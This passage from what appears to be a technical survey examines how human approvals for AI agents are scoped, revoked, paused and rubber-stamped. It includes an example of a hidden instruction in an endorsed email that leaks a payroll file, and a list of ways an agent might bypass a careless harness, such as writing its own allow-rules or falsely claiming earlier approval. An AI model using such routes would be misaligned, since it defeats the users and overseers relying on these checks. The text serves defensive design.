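Nobody has reported using guarded commits in a working product. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial plans with 333 branching patterns. In the faulty plans, an approval was missing, was of the wrong kind or covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds those three faults, but the researchers wrote the plans themselves, and the test didn't involve the adapter or any credentials.

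The researchers also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 public traces of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases with a stored artifact, the replay produced the recorded hash. Past decisions can therefore be turned into such records, but the replay doesn't show whether the design would stop a changed file in practice. The traces contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers had to invent some to test the credential check. They tested the reuse of earlier decisions on the same traces.

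Another limitation is that the validator can't handle loops in the plans, so a designer has to write out each possible repetition as a separate step. This suits a fixed procedure such as publishing a translation, but it is much harder for an agent that chooses its next step as it goes, because one unplanned but harmless step would block the action. The design also allows only one decision-maker at each approval step, so it doesn't yet cover an email that both the user and the finance manager must approve.

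Researchers have tested related designs with live agents, but only in experimental settings. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, the approval or the facts behind it changed before the approved call ran. Unmodified LangChain carried out all 28 affected changes across 23 runs, and a version with a final check refused all 28. After a refusal, four of the five models first read the current state of the ticket. They then made 19 properly approved changes and no unapproved ones.

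Zhang and colleagues also check the result of the action. Where a database allows it, their system holds the changes back, compares them with the approved ones and cancels them if they differ. In a test on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct run and stopped every incorrect change.

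## How far an approval reaches: one action, one session or a standing exception

The user has approved an email with 12 supplier totals, and the adapter has sent exactly that email. An hour later, the agent finds a mistake in one total and tries to send the auditor a corrected file. Whether the monitor prompts the user again depends on how it handled the first approval. Agent products typically offer "Allow once" and "Always allow" buttons, but "always" can mean several things.

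### Four effects of a "yes"

One rule similar to Schneider's allows an agent that has read a private file to email only people the user has approved since it read the file. An automaton with three states can enforce this rule.

| Current state | Agent reads a private file | Agent emails the auditor | Agent emails someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private file read | Go to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
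| File read | Stay | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| File read, auditor approved | Go to "file read" | Stay | Ask the user |

The agent has read the invoices, so the automaton is in the state "file read" when the agent asks to email the auditor. If the user agrees, the email goes out, but the monitor can treat later emails in four ways.

| Effect of the "yes" | State afterwards | Another email to the auditor | Email to someone else | Email to the auditor after reading another private file |
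|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow this email only | File read | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Remember the approval | File read, auditor approved | Allows | Asks | Asks |
| Clear the label | No private file read | Allows | Allows | Asks |
| Drop the rule | File read, but no longer checked | Allows | Allows | Allows |

"Allow this email only" is the only option that makes a one-time exception. If the monitor records the approval, the agent can send the corrected totals to the same recipient without another approval, but it can also send the raw rows, because this automaton stores the recipient and not what the user agreed to send. If the monitor clears the label, the agent can send the invoices to anyone. If the monitor drops the rule, the agent can also send the payroll file it reads tomorrow.

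According to Microsoft, an approval in its Agent Framework covers only the call that broke the rule, and the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the untrusted content. The next call that breaks the rule therefore requires another approval. By contrast, IsolateGPT and GAAP, two research systems in the survey by Michael and Roesner, treat each answer as a change to the policy and apply it to later requests.

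A monitor should always record an approved action as something that happened, and decide separately whether the approval covers anything else. Leaving the action out of the record can make the monitor too permissive. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 cap has transferred $4,000, and the user approves another $2,000. If the monitor leaves the total at $4,000, the agent can transfer a further $1,000 without approval, even though it has already transferred $6,000. If the monitor raises the total to $6,000, every later transfer needs approval.

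### Ten approvals or one endorsement

Some tasks generate the same question many times. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires an action that the agent may take only in a trusted conversation. The email comes from an untrusted source, so their agent, Prudentia, at first sees only a placeholder for its text. The agent then has two ways to open it:

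| How the agent opens the email | Label on the conversation | Questions for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Without endorsement | trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted | 10, one for each action |
| With endorsement | trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted | 1, about the email |

Instead of approving an action, the user can endorse the data it depends on. When the user endorses the email, the monitor changes its label from untrusted to trusted, so opening it doesn't affect the conversation's label or cause later actions to violate the rule. Endorsement reduces the number of questions only if at least two consequential actions follow. It makes no difference if one follows, and adds an unnecessary question if none do. Prudentia therefore lets the model choose whether to request endorsement or approval. On tasks where the agent has to read untrusted text to decide what to do, it asked up to 2.5 times fewer questions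 than other designs.

Endorsing the whole email reduces the number of approvals but can let through instructions the user hasn't seen. Suppose the email also contains an eleventh instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the payroll file to an outside address. If the user approves each action separately, they will see a request to send the payroll file to a stranger and can refuse it. If the user has endorsed the email, the conversation is still trusted and the agent can follow the hidden instruction without asking again.

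Prudentia's rules for outgoing data make such a mistake worse. A tool that sends data out may run if the decision to call it came from a trusted conversation or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The recipient at the outside address isn't allowed to read the payroll file, but the conversation counts as trusted after the endorsement, so the monitor would still allow the file to be sent. A single wrong endorsement can therefore disable the protection against both leaks and injected instructions. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this case.

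A safer endorsement would show the user all of the email's text, including anything the formatting hides, and would apply only to certain actions. A designer could limit it to the tools that Prudentia's model has to list beforehand, so that an email endorsed for creating calendar entries couldn't authorise sending a file. Another option is to let the agent read the email while still treating it as untrusted, work out the ten actions and present them for approval together. The user would see every action but answer only once, and the agent would still have to ask before taking an eleventh. The published design includes neither option.

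### Why Prudentia leaves out declassification

Declassification is the secrecy counterpart of endorsement, which applies to trust. It lowers a secrecy label so that more people may read the data. Kolluri and colleagues considered offering both but decided against declassification. They argued that whether to release private information often depends heavily on the situation, which approving individual calls accounts for better than a blanket declassification.

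In the example of the unanswered email, Alex may be happy for Marco to see one sales figure in one reply. If Alex approves that reply, the figures keep the label {Alex}, and the monitor requires approval again before anything else goes out. If Alex declassifies the figures, they can also go to a customer or a competitor. A designer could offer a middle option that adds only Marco to the readers, so that later replies to him wouldn't need approval either. But Alex may not have the authority even to add Marco, because the figures came from Priya.

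The same argument applies to endorsement, though less strongly. Kolluri and colleagues treat trust as a property of the text, which makes a single decision about it reasonable, but how far to trust a text can also depend on what the agent will use it for. A supplier's email may reliably show which invoices are unpaid but be a poor source for a new bank account number, and a user who endorses it for the first purpose has also endorsed it for the second.

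### When an earlier answer can count again

Instead of changing the rule or a label, a system can keep the rule in force and compare each new request with past ones. If the user has already answered the same question, the system reuses the answer. In the guarded-commit design, Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this under three conditions:

- The rules have the same version as when the person answered.
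- The new context is equivalent to the old one.
- The person who answered still has the authority to approve such an action.

If any condition fails, the system sends the action to a person for approval. For example, a finance manager's approval from May shouldn't count in June if the manager has since left the company. The system can check the manager's authority by requiring a proof of authority that is still valid, or by looking for a revocation when the approval is reused.

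Equivalence is the hardest condition to define. The design reduces each request to a key, a standardised set of the details that matter, and treats two requests as equivalent only if their keys match exactly. For a code change, the key contains the project, the rule version, the results of automated checks and the cleaned-up diff.

Each reuse also creates a new ledger entry for the current file and context. The entry points to the original decision, and a reused decision can't be the source for another reuse, so an auditor can trace every action directly to a person's answer or to a rule that authorised it.

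To estimate what reuse would save, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded reviews in order. Whenever the keys matched, they reused the earlier answer and compared it with the person's actual decision. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Type of review | Records | Reviews avoided | Disagreements, as a share of all records | Disagreements, as a share of avoided reviews |
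|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | about 4% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | about 38% |

The strict key for code changes produced few disagreements but saved almost no work. The key for writing suggestions eliminated most reviews, but it contained only the preceding text, the prompt template and the rule version. Because it left out the suggestion itself, the system could apply a person's answer about one suggestion to another. The key for translations had the same weakness, because it contained the source text but not the machine translation. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves treat reuse as safe only if the key includes everything relevant to the decision or a separate check covers what is missing.

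They also tried rules that skip review for a whole class of cases. A rule for code changes that affect only documentation raised the share of avoided reviews from 0.9% to 8.5%, with disagreements in about 0.1% of all records. A rule for short, low-risk translations skipped review if the translation used the right glossary terms and had the right structure. This raised the share of avoided reviews to 25.0% but doubled disagreements to 10.6%, and people had decided differently from the rule in about 63% of the cases it added. In the disagreements that a keyword search could classify, people had mostly smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, which the rule's checks didn't cover.

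A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since two careful reviewers may judge the same action differently. The replay also couldn't properly test the condition about the reviewers' authority. Still, the results are a warning about history-dependent rules. A key made of "email, auditor, report.csv" would match whether the file held totals or raw rows, so the key also has to include where the data came from and what the agent did with it.

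### What users do with "always allow"

Most standing exceptions in use today are much cruder. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or of those with a rule. The two kinds of rule differ little in practice, because an agent that can run Python can run almost anything.

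62% of users had bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses prompts. Anthropic published these figures to argue for its automated reviewer, but they come from users' settings and behaviour rather than a survey.

People say they want narrower approvals. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permission requests, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time, and 81.3% are more likely to agree if the access has clear limits. In Yan's simulated day, participants chose "allow" for only ten of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "allow" rules let 15 unrequested actions run without asking the user, while the "never" rules blocked 31. Standing decisions can therefore protect users as well as expose them.

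Part of the problem may be that the available buttons don't let people express what they want. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and lets the user choose how much an approval covers. It reduces each tool call to four properties: the data it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call changes. When an agent asks to search a file for prices, for example, the user can allow searches of that file or of the whole sales folder. Later searches inside the chosen boundary run without asking the user again, but a search of the user's home directory requires a new approval.

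Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions by six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash caught 278, or 95.5%. An "always allow" button for a whole tool necessarily caught none, because it stops all further prompts after the first "yes". The comparison also favours ConLeash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted as crossings. Still, about one call in five went beyond what the user had agreed to, which shows how much a single click can cover.

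In a study of 16 people, 13 said beforehand that they use "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Participants gave standing approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Clear limits made people more willing to grant standing exceptions, but this helps only if the limits are right. A language model works out the four properties of each call, and its errors can cause missed or unnecessary prompts.

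An approval with the right scope can still be dangerous in combination with others. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user sets a rule at the start of the session against sending files from outside the project to external recipients. The user also allows the agent to send email and to search more widely. The agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash tracks the file's label through the compression and blocks the email under the user's rule, which no later approval can override. Participants wrote 48 such rules in ordinary language, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

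An approval can also be limited in time. *SkillGuard*, a permission system for the add-on skills that extend an agent, offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny". According to *SkillGuard* (2026), a session approval copies the limits of the original rule, so it stops repeated questions without giving the agent any more access. The tests didn't include users' answers, so how people would use the session option is unknown. ConLeash can't express time limits such as "allow for today".

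### What smartphones showed about asking once

Smartphones already use approvals that cover more than one request. Since version 6, Android has asked the user the first time an app requests a sensitive type of data, such as location, and then applied the answer to every later request by that app for the same type. Previously, users accepted all of an app's permissions when they installed it.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well a person's first answer about an app's access to a type of data predicts that person's later answers about the same app and data type. In the study, 131 people used modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed a request that an app had just made.

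The first answer matched the later ones 84.6% of the time for the median participant. The match was 93.3% for the roughly half of participants who nearly always allowed or nearly always refused. For the other 47%, who decided differently depending on the situation, such as whether they were using the app at the time, it was only 64.5%. Reusing the first answer would have released the median participant's data against their wishes in 6.6% of cases and denied them a function they wanted in 5.0%. Wijesekera and colleagues report that in an earlier field study, *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), asking on first use failed to meet users' expectations more than half the time.

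Asking more often didn't help by itself. When the researchers simulated a separate question for an app's background requests, the number of prompts rose from 12.3 to 15.8 per person over the study, but the share of decisions matched was no better, at 83.3%. A model that learned from each person's earlier answers, and prompted them only when its confidence was low, matched about 95% of decisions.

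These participants answered about one question a day, and their answers did not affect what the phone did. A coding agent can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A system that turned ten quick approvals into a rule might therefore allow actions the user does not want.

Asking for approval only once undermines a history-dependent rule. A standing exception for "emails to the auditor" lets those emails through regardless of what the agent did beforehand, which is what the rule was meant to check.

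### Taking an approval back

Users also need a way to withdraw an exception they regret. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, so users cannot withdraw an exception partway through a long task. Two other systems adjust their policies based on the user's answers but do not let the user prevent or reverse the changes.

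The five commercial agents in the survey were generally better at this, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, didn't let users revoke access to a folder within the app once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were operating system settings, where available, or uninstalling the app. They tested the agents in May and June 2026, so the product may have changed since.

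An exception can also become inactive without disappearing. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, but it leaves them in the settings file. They take effect again when the user switches to another mode, possibly months after writing them.

Revoking an endorsement also means revoking the trust that other items inherited from it. Suppose the agent has turned the to-do email into a project plan, which inherited the email's trusted label, and the user then learns that the email was malicious. The monitor has to use its lineage record to find everything the agent made from the email, mark it untrusted, and stop any action still waiting to run. It can list messages that have already gone out, but it can't recall them.

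Finally, the agent must not be able to write its own exceptions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends storing standing approvals where the model can't write. A file that only the user can edit meets this condition. A file in the project folder is easier to share with colleagues, but other people and programs may be able to change it. An approval kept in session memory needs no file but is lost at a restart. The paper also lists ways an agent might get around a careless design: a sandboxed command may still be able to write to the user's settings, or the text of a call may falsely claim that the user approved it earlier.

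### Choosing scope, expiry and revocation

The following procedure brings these findings together, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Start with a one-time exception. Record the action in the monitor's history, so that totals and lineage stay correct, and leave the labels and the rule as they are.

2. Offer something wider only if the same question is likely to come back. If one document leads to many actions, let the user approve the list of actions together. Offer endorsement only if the user can read the whole document and knows who wrote it, and limit it to the kinds of action the task needs.

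3. Describe the exception by what made the action acceptable. For the invoice task, this could be "emails to this auditor that contain one total per supplier, calculated from the invoice table". Show this description beside the button. If the monitor can't check one of the conditions, such as whether a file contains only totals, it should keep asking. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests treating "always allow" as "allow once" on a phone, where the user can't read what the approval covers.

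4. Check firm prohibitions before exceptions, so that even "always" can't override a company ban.

5. Let the exception end with the task unless the user chooses a later date. End it sooner if the rule changes, the approver loses the authority to grant it, or the agent reads a new private or untrusted source that could affect the action. In the automaton above, the return from "file read, auditor approved" to "file read" is an expiry of this kind.

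6. Keep all active exceptions in one list that the user can open and the agent can't edit. For each one, show who granted it, when it ends and which actions it has let through. A withdrawal should take effect before the next action, including in sessions that the user reopens later.

7. Test the limits before relying on them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes a simple test for approvals of an exact command: save one, change a single byte of the command, and confirm that the monitor asks again. For a history-dependent rule, the designer should also keep the call identical and change what happened before it.

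Under such an exception, the agent can send the auditor the corrected file with 12 totals without another approval. The monitor still requests approval if the agent puts the raw rows into a file with the same name, and again next month, when the user gives the agent a new set of invoices.

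## Pausing a long task while a person decides

A month later, the user starts the invoice task again just before going to bed. At eleven o'clock the agent tries to email the new report.csv to the auditor, and the monitor sends an approval request. The user reads it at seven the next morning. Until then, the agent has to stop or find other work, and the system has to keep everything it needs to act on the answer.

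### How long a request may wait

In Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens, the median decision with the Ledger took about 33 seconds. Those participants already had the request in front of them, whereas a real approver first has to notice it. The table below illustrates how much this extra delay matters. It uses the average of 1.2 requests per completed task from Kim and colleagues' office tasks and assumes that the agent does nothing while it waits.

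| Illustrative assumption | Idle time |
|---|---|
| Someone answers every request in 33 seconds | 1.2 × 33 s ≈ 40 s per task |
| Every request waits eight hours, one after another | 1.2 × 8 h = 9.6 h per task |
| A task has two requests, one overnight and one the next morning | 8 h + 33 s |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because the user is awake by the time the second request arrives. Eight hours is about 870 times as long as 33 seconds, so sending the request to someone who is awake saves far more time than making the request quicker to read. The office tasks typically took about a minute to run, so a task that lasts all night would probably need more than 1.2 approvals.

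Published studies of real deployments don't appear to report how long people take to answer approval requests. The nearest figures are in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but 10% of gaps lasted more than 20.6 minutes and 1% more than 13.9 hours. Users spent part of each gap reading, thinking and typing, so they might answer a yes-or-no request sooner.

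For Codex, Zhu and colleagues also compared the total time for each tool call with the time the tool itself took. The difference was ten seconds or less for 99% of calls. This difference may include waits for approval as well as start-up time and other overhead, and many calls probably needed no approval.

Decisions take longer in code review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents proposed on GitHub, and reports that projects merged the successful fixes after a median of 1.2 hours and closed the rejected ones after 24.3 hours. These times don't always reflect a person's decision, because the coding agent Devin closes its own proposals after seven days without activity.

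Many deployed agents can wait for a person to decide. Of the 20 cases that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied in detail, only five needed real-time responses, and seven involved human review with relaxed timing. Designers should therefore plan for decisions that take anywhere from seconds to days.

### What has to survive the pause

Four things have to last until the answer arrives:

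| What to save | In the invoice task | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | The user's instructions, the conversation and the working files | The agent can't finish the task |
| The monitor's memory | The state "file read", the labels and the ancestry of report.csv | The monitor may allow an email it should stop |
| The pending action | The exact message, recipient and attachment | The agent may write a different email after the approval |
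| The evidence | The user's restriction, the relevant steps and a copy of the file | The approver can't check the request |

The monitor's memory is the easiest to overlook, because the agent can resume without it. If the automaton returns to "no file read" after a restart, the agent can send the invoices to anyone. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes a design that avoids this and proves that a denial, a retry or a restart leaves the automaton's state unchanged. A restart also never leaves an update half finished. FLOWSH's file labels survive a restart too, but the system has to save the conversation's label along with the conversation.

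*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the complete pending call, including its parameters and the risk assessment. After approval, the system runs the saved call instead of having the model write it again, because the model could change the details.

The system described in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves the conversation and the working files before it announces the pause. If it sent the request first and then crashed, the user might approve an email that no longer existed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* likewise recommends putting the evidence in durable storage before notifying the approver. Approvers without access to the approval system can get a link that expires after a short time.

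### Keeping the process open or saving it

The simplest way to preserve the agent's state during a pause is to leave its process running. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that keeps its session live while a request is open and extends it whenever the user is active. This works well if the user will answer within minutes, but a crash can still destroy anything stored only in the process's memory.

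An open process also takes up capacity. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, studied AgentCore, an AWS service that gives each agent session its own virtual machine. AWS doesn't charge for processor time while a session waits, but it does charge for memory. The waiting session also counts towards the account's limit of 5,000 active sessions, or 2,500 in most regions. A thousand invoice tasks waiting overnight would take up a thousand of those places.

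AgentCore closes idle sessions after 15 minutes by default. A developer can keep a session open by running the wait for a person's decision as a background task, during which the agent reports that it is busy. AWS warns that if the wait blocks these status reports, AgentCore ends the session after 15 minutes.

The alternative is to save the state, stop the process and resume later. Current products do this in different ways:

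| Product | During the wait | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Step Functions | The workflow pauses and issues a token | An approval app returns the token with the answer, and the workflow continues |
| Cloudflare Workflows | The workflow can wait for months without a running agent | The workflow continues from the approval step |
| Cloudflare Code Mode | The system stores the pending call and its arguments | The agent's code runs again, with the results of completed calls supplied from a log |
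| LangGraph | The system saves the state and waits indefinitely | The paused step runs again from its beginning |

AWS recommends Step Functions when someone other than the user approves the action. If the user is present, AWS also offers a simpler yes-or-no confirmation inside the application. The two Cloudflare rows are based on Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, which describes pausing a whole task or a single call within model-written code.

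LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain, can repeat work when it resumes. According to LangChain, any code before the pause within the same step runs again. If a step emails a colleague and then asks for approval to email the auditor, the colleague gets two messages. The developer can prevent this by putting the approval request in its own step. Cloudflare's Code Mode avoids the problem by reusing the logged result of the first email. LangGraph also needs a checkpointer to save its state. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) warns that a paused case can't finish without one.

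Saving an agent's state takes little time compared with a wait of minutes. In Sreenivasa's tests, LangGraph needed less than a millisecond of processor time to save a 40-step conversation in memory, although saving it to a remote store would add a network delay. A system could therefore save its state before every approval request, keep the process open for a few minutes in case the user answers quickly, and then shut it down if no answer has come.

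Some platforms can suspend a session. On AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, the customer then pays only for storage. But Sreenivasa found that a suspended session still counts towards the account's memory limit, so suspending it doesn't free capacity.

### Staged files and blocked network requests

FLOWSH, the monitored shell by Kim and colleagues, handles file changes and network requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't take back data that a server has received.

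When a command changes files, FLOWSH puts the changes in a separate layer. The command can read its own changes, but other programs on the computer can't. After the command ends, FLOWSH checks the changes against the rules and applies them if all are allowed. If any change breaks a rule, the user approves or denies the whole set.

Applying only the permitted changes could leave the files inconsistent. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a command renames a file and updates its location in a protected settings file. If FLOWSH applied the new name but not the new setting, the setting would point to a file that no longer exists. A denial therefore discards the permitted changes too. The user can then ask the agent for a new command that makes only the permitted changes.

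For a network request, FLOWSH has to decide before anything leaves the computer. The steps are as follows:

1. FLOWSH blocks the request, and the command continues with an error in place of the reply.
2. When the command ends, FLOWSH gives the agent an approval ID for the blocked combination of data label and destination.
3. The agent includes this ID with its next command, and FLOWSH asks the user before running it.
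4. If the user agrees, FLOWSH allows data with that label to go to that destination during that command only.

This applies even to requests that only fetch a page, because the address can contain private data. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

In the morning, staged files are ready to apply because the command has already finished. If a request was blocked instead, the agent has to run a command again, which can repeat other effects. For example, if a script adds a line to a file and then uploads the file, a second run may add the line again. The approver also has to read the new command closely, because supplier totals and raw invoice rows can carry the same label.

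If the user edits a file during a long wait for approval, applying the agent's staged version could overwrite the edit. Kim and colleagues automatically denied blocked file changes in their timing tests, so the tests don't show how well staging works over several hours.

### When the answer is late

A system that waits for an answer needs a rule for what happens if none comes. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for developers, sets a limit of 300 seconds, after which the system denies the action. Microsoft argues that silence should not count as approval, since an action that could safely go ahead without an answer would rarely need an approval request.

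Denying the invoice email when nobody answers is the right default, but a five-minute timeout is too short for an overnight task. Even during the day, more than one request in ten would expire if people took as long to answer approvals as the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study took to send their next messages. The agent should also know whether the user refused or didn't answer. If the user refused, it should change its plan, but if the request timed out, it can leave the question until morning. If the user approves late, the system should check the action again before deciding whether to run it.

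The system can also turn to a second approver. In Cloudflare's example of an expense claim, the agent sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. If the second approver doesn't answer either, AWS advises blocking the action in most cases. AWS also recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue.

A second approver helps only if that person has the authority and knowledge to decide. The system should also escalate a request only when the first approver hasn't responded. If it sent refused requests to someone else, an agent could keep asking until somebody agreed.

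The third choice is to let the agent do other work. In the design of *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and continues with other tasks until it receives a message with the outcome. While the invoice email waits, the agent could match next month's payments to their orders. If it had three hours of such work, its idle time would fall from eight hours to five. When the agent runs out of work, the system should stop it. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a system that records whether anyone is attending to a paused task, so that an unattended worker can stop spending money.

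### Other work can change the history

Work that doesn't need the user's answer can still affect the pending action. If the agent reads a stranger's web page while it waits, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the monitor may then have to ask about actions it would have allowed before. The agent could also change the consequence of the pending action, as in the earlier example of the payroll file in a shared folder.

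Parallel requests can also conflict. Suppose a company requires approval both for opening the payroll file and for posting on a public forum, and bans public posts once an agent has seen the payroll. An agent attempts both actions in parallel. The monitor prepares both requests before the agent has seen the payroll, so neither request mentions the ban. LangChain lets a user answer several requests at once. If the user allows both and the agent opens the payroll file first, the approved post breaks the rule.

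The monitor should run approved actions one at a time and check each against a history that includes the previous one. A pause may not stop everything else. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that all five tested frameworks with an approval step before actions could run a parallel action during the pause.

Before letting the agent continue, the monitor could check whether the next step would change anything the pending request depends on. It would let the agent open the canteen menu but make it wait before opening the payroll file. Alternatively, the other work could run in a separate session with its own files and labels. The agent would then need a new check before bringing any results back into the invoice task.

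### What to check again on resumption

While an agent is paused, other people and programs may change the facts it relies on. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. One of them then leaves the company. When the agent resumes from its saved state, it uses the old list and sends documents to the former employee. The paper found no general mechanism that rechecks all such outside facts when a system restores an agent. Restoring a full copy of the agent's computer wouldn't help, because the current list is on another system.

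The system first has to check that it has restored the task correctly. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, compares tool outputs, database values and file hashes with the saved versions before it lets the model act. The system then has to look for legitimate changes made since the pause. As before any approved action, it compares the file, the recipient, the rules and the consequence with those in the approval record. After a long wait, it also has to update the labels, because someone may have changed who is allowed to read the invoices.

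A change can also make the approval unnecessary. If the owner of the data adds the auditor to the permitted readers overnight, the email may no longer break any rule, in which case the monitor can withdraw the request. If the monitor has to request approval again because the consequence is now worse, it should highlight the difference so that the user doesn't have to reread the whole request.

*Beyond Approved Actions* reports a test of whether a new process could correctly decide what to continue after the original process had stopped. The paper's system rejected changed plans and out-of-date or reused approvals. The new process also refused to continue in all 90 runs where the original had saved a correct result but stopped before recording that the step was complete. This prevents an agent from building on uncertain work, but someone has to confirm the result before the task can continue.

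### How often to ask during a long task

Asking earlier can reduce the wasted time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often an agent should stop for a user to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks. When a result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

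Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to check. If the user has confirmed the work up to one step, the expected time to finish, with the next check at a later step, is

check time + P(no error) × remaining time + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find, correct and redo + remaining time).

P is probability, and Σ sums over the steps since the last check where the first error could have occurred. The "remaining time" depends on the last step the user has confirmed. The model works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks that give the lowest total. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90%. Once the user has checked step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

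The researchers then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants took an average of 264.7 seconds per task when they checked only at the end and 228.9 seconds with the scheduled checks, a reduction of 13.5%. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

| Position of the error | Change in time with scheduled checks |
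|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Early checks save the most because an early mistake spoils more of the later work. But these savings depend on the agent making many mistakes. The simulated agent got 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, depending on the task, so only about a third of its runs would contain no error. An agent that got 99% of steps right would complete about 85% of 16-step tasks without an error, so checks would save much less rework.

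Participants were also at the screen throughout, so a check took only the time needed to look. If a person might take eight hours to respond to each check, the same model would schedule far fewer. The participants checked whether the agent's work was correct, not whether an action broke a rule. Even if the agent is usually accurate, a monitor can't skip a request about a forbidden email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

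Their result on early errors suggests a way to shorten the overnight wait. Before the user goes to bed, the agent could ask whether supplier totals count as "summary totals" and who may approve the email if the user is asleep. The monitor would still have to check the finished file, but the agent wouldn't spend the night preparing a report that the user would refuse.

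## Whether approvers really review: fatigue, rubber-stamping and how to test for them

At seven in the morning, the user finds the invoice request in a queue with a dozen others from agents that worked overnight, and allows them all in under a minute. The monitor kept the right evidence and the request displayed it, but the user never read it. Approving requests without judging them is called rubber-stamping. One cause is approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many requests. Salerno and colleagues also point to habit and pressure to deliver work.

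### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous request during ordinary work. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

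Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The fall fits approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so unless the command's position was chosen randomly, part of the fall may reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers would have allowed the command even if they had stayed as alert as they were at the start. Limiting prompts per session would therefore leave most of the failures.

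The testers may have been careless because they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in the test environment could do damage. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make the automated reviewer the default.

The larger limitation for history-dependent rules is that each prompt concerned a single command, and the screen showed everything a tester needed to refuse it. In the invoice case, the command looks harmless and the evidence is in earlier steps, so the violation should be harder to catch. But a monitor that asks only about possible violations sends far fewer requests. Kim and colleagues measured 1.2 requests per completed task on office work, and at that rate a user would need about 42 tasks to reach 50 requests.

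Approvers' expectations seem to matter a great deal. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the conventional screen refused 45% of the rule-breaking requests, although two-thirds of the violations depended on history that the screen didn't show. They knew that their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests broke a rule, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were there to write code.

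### Why a high approval rate proves little

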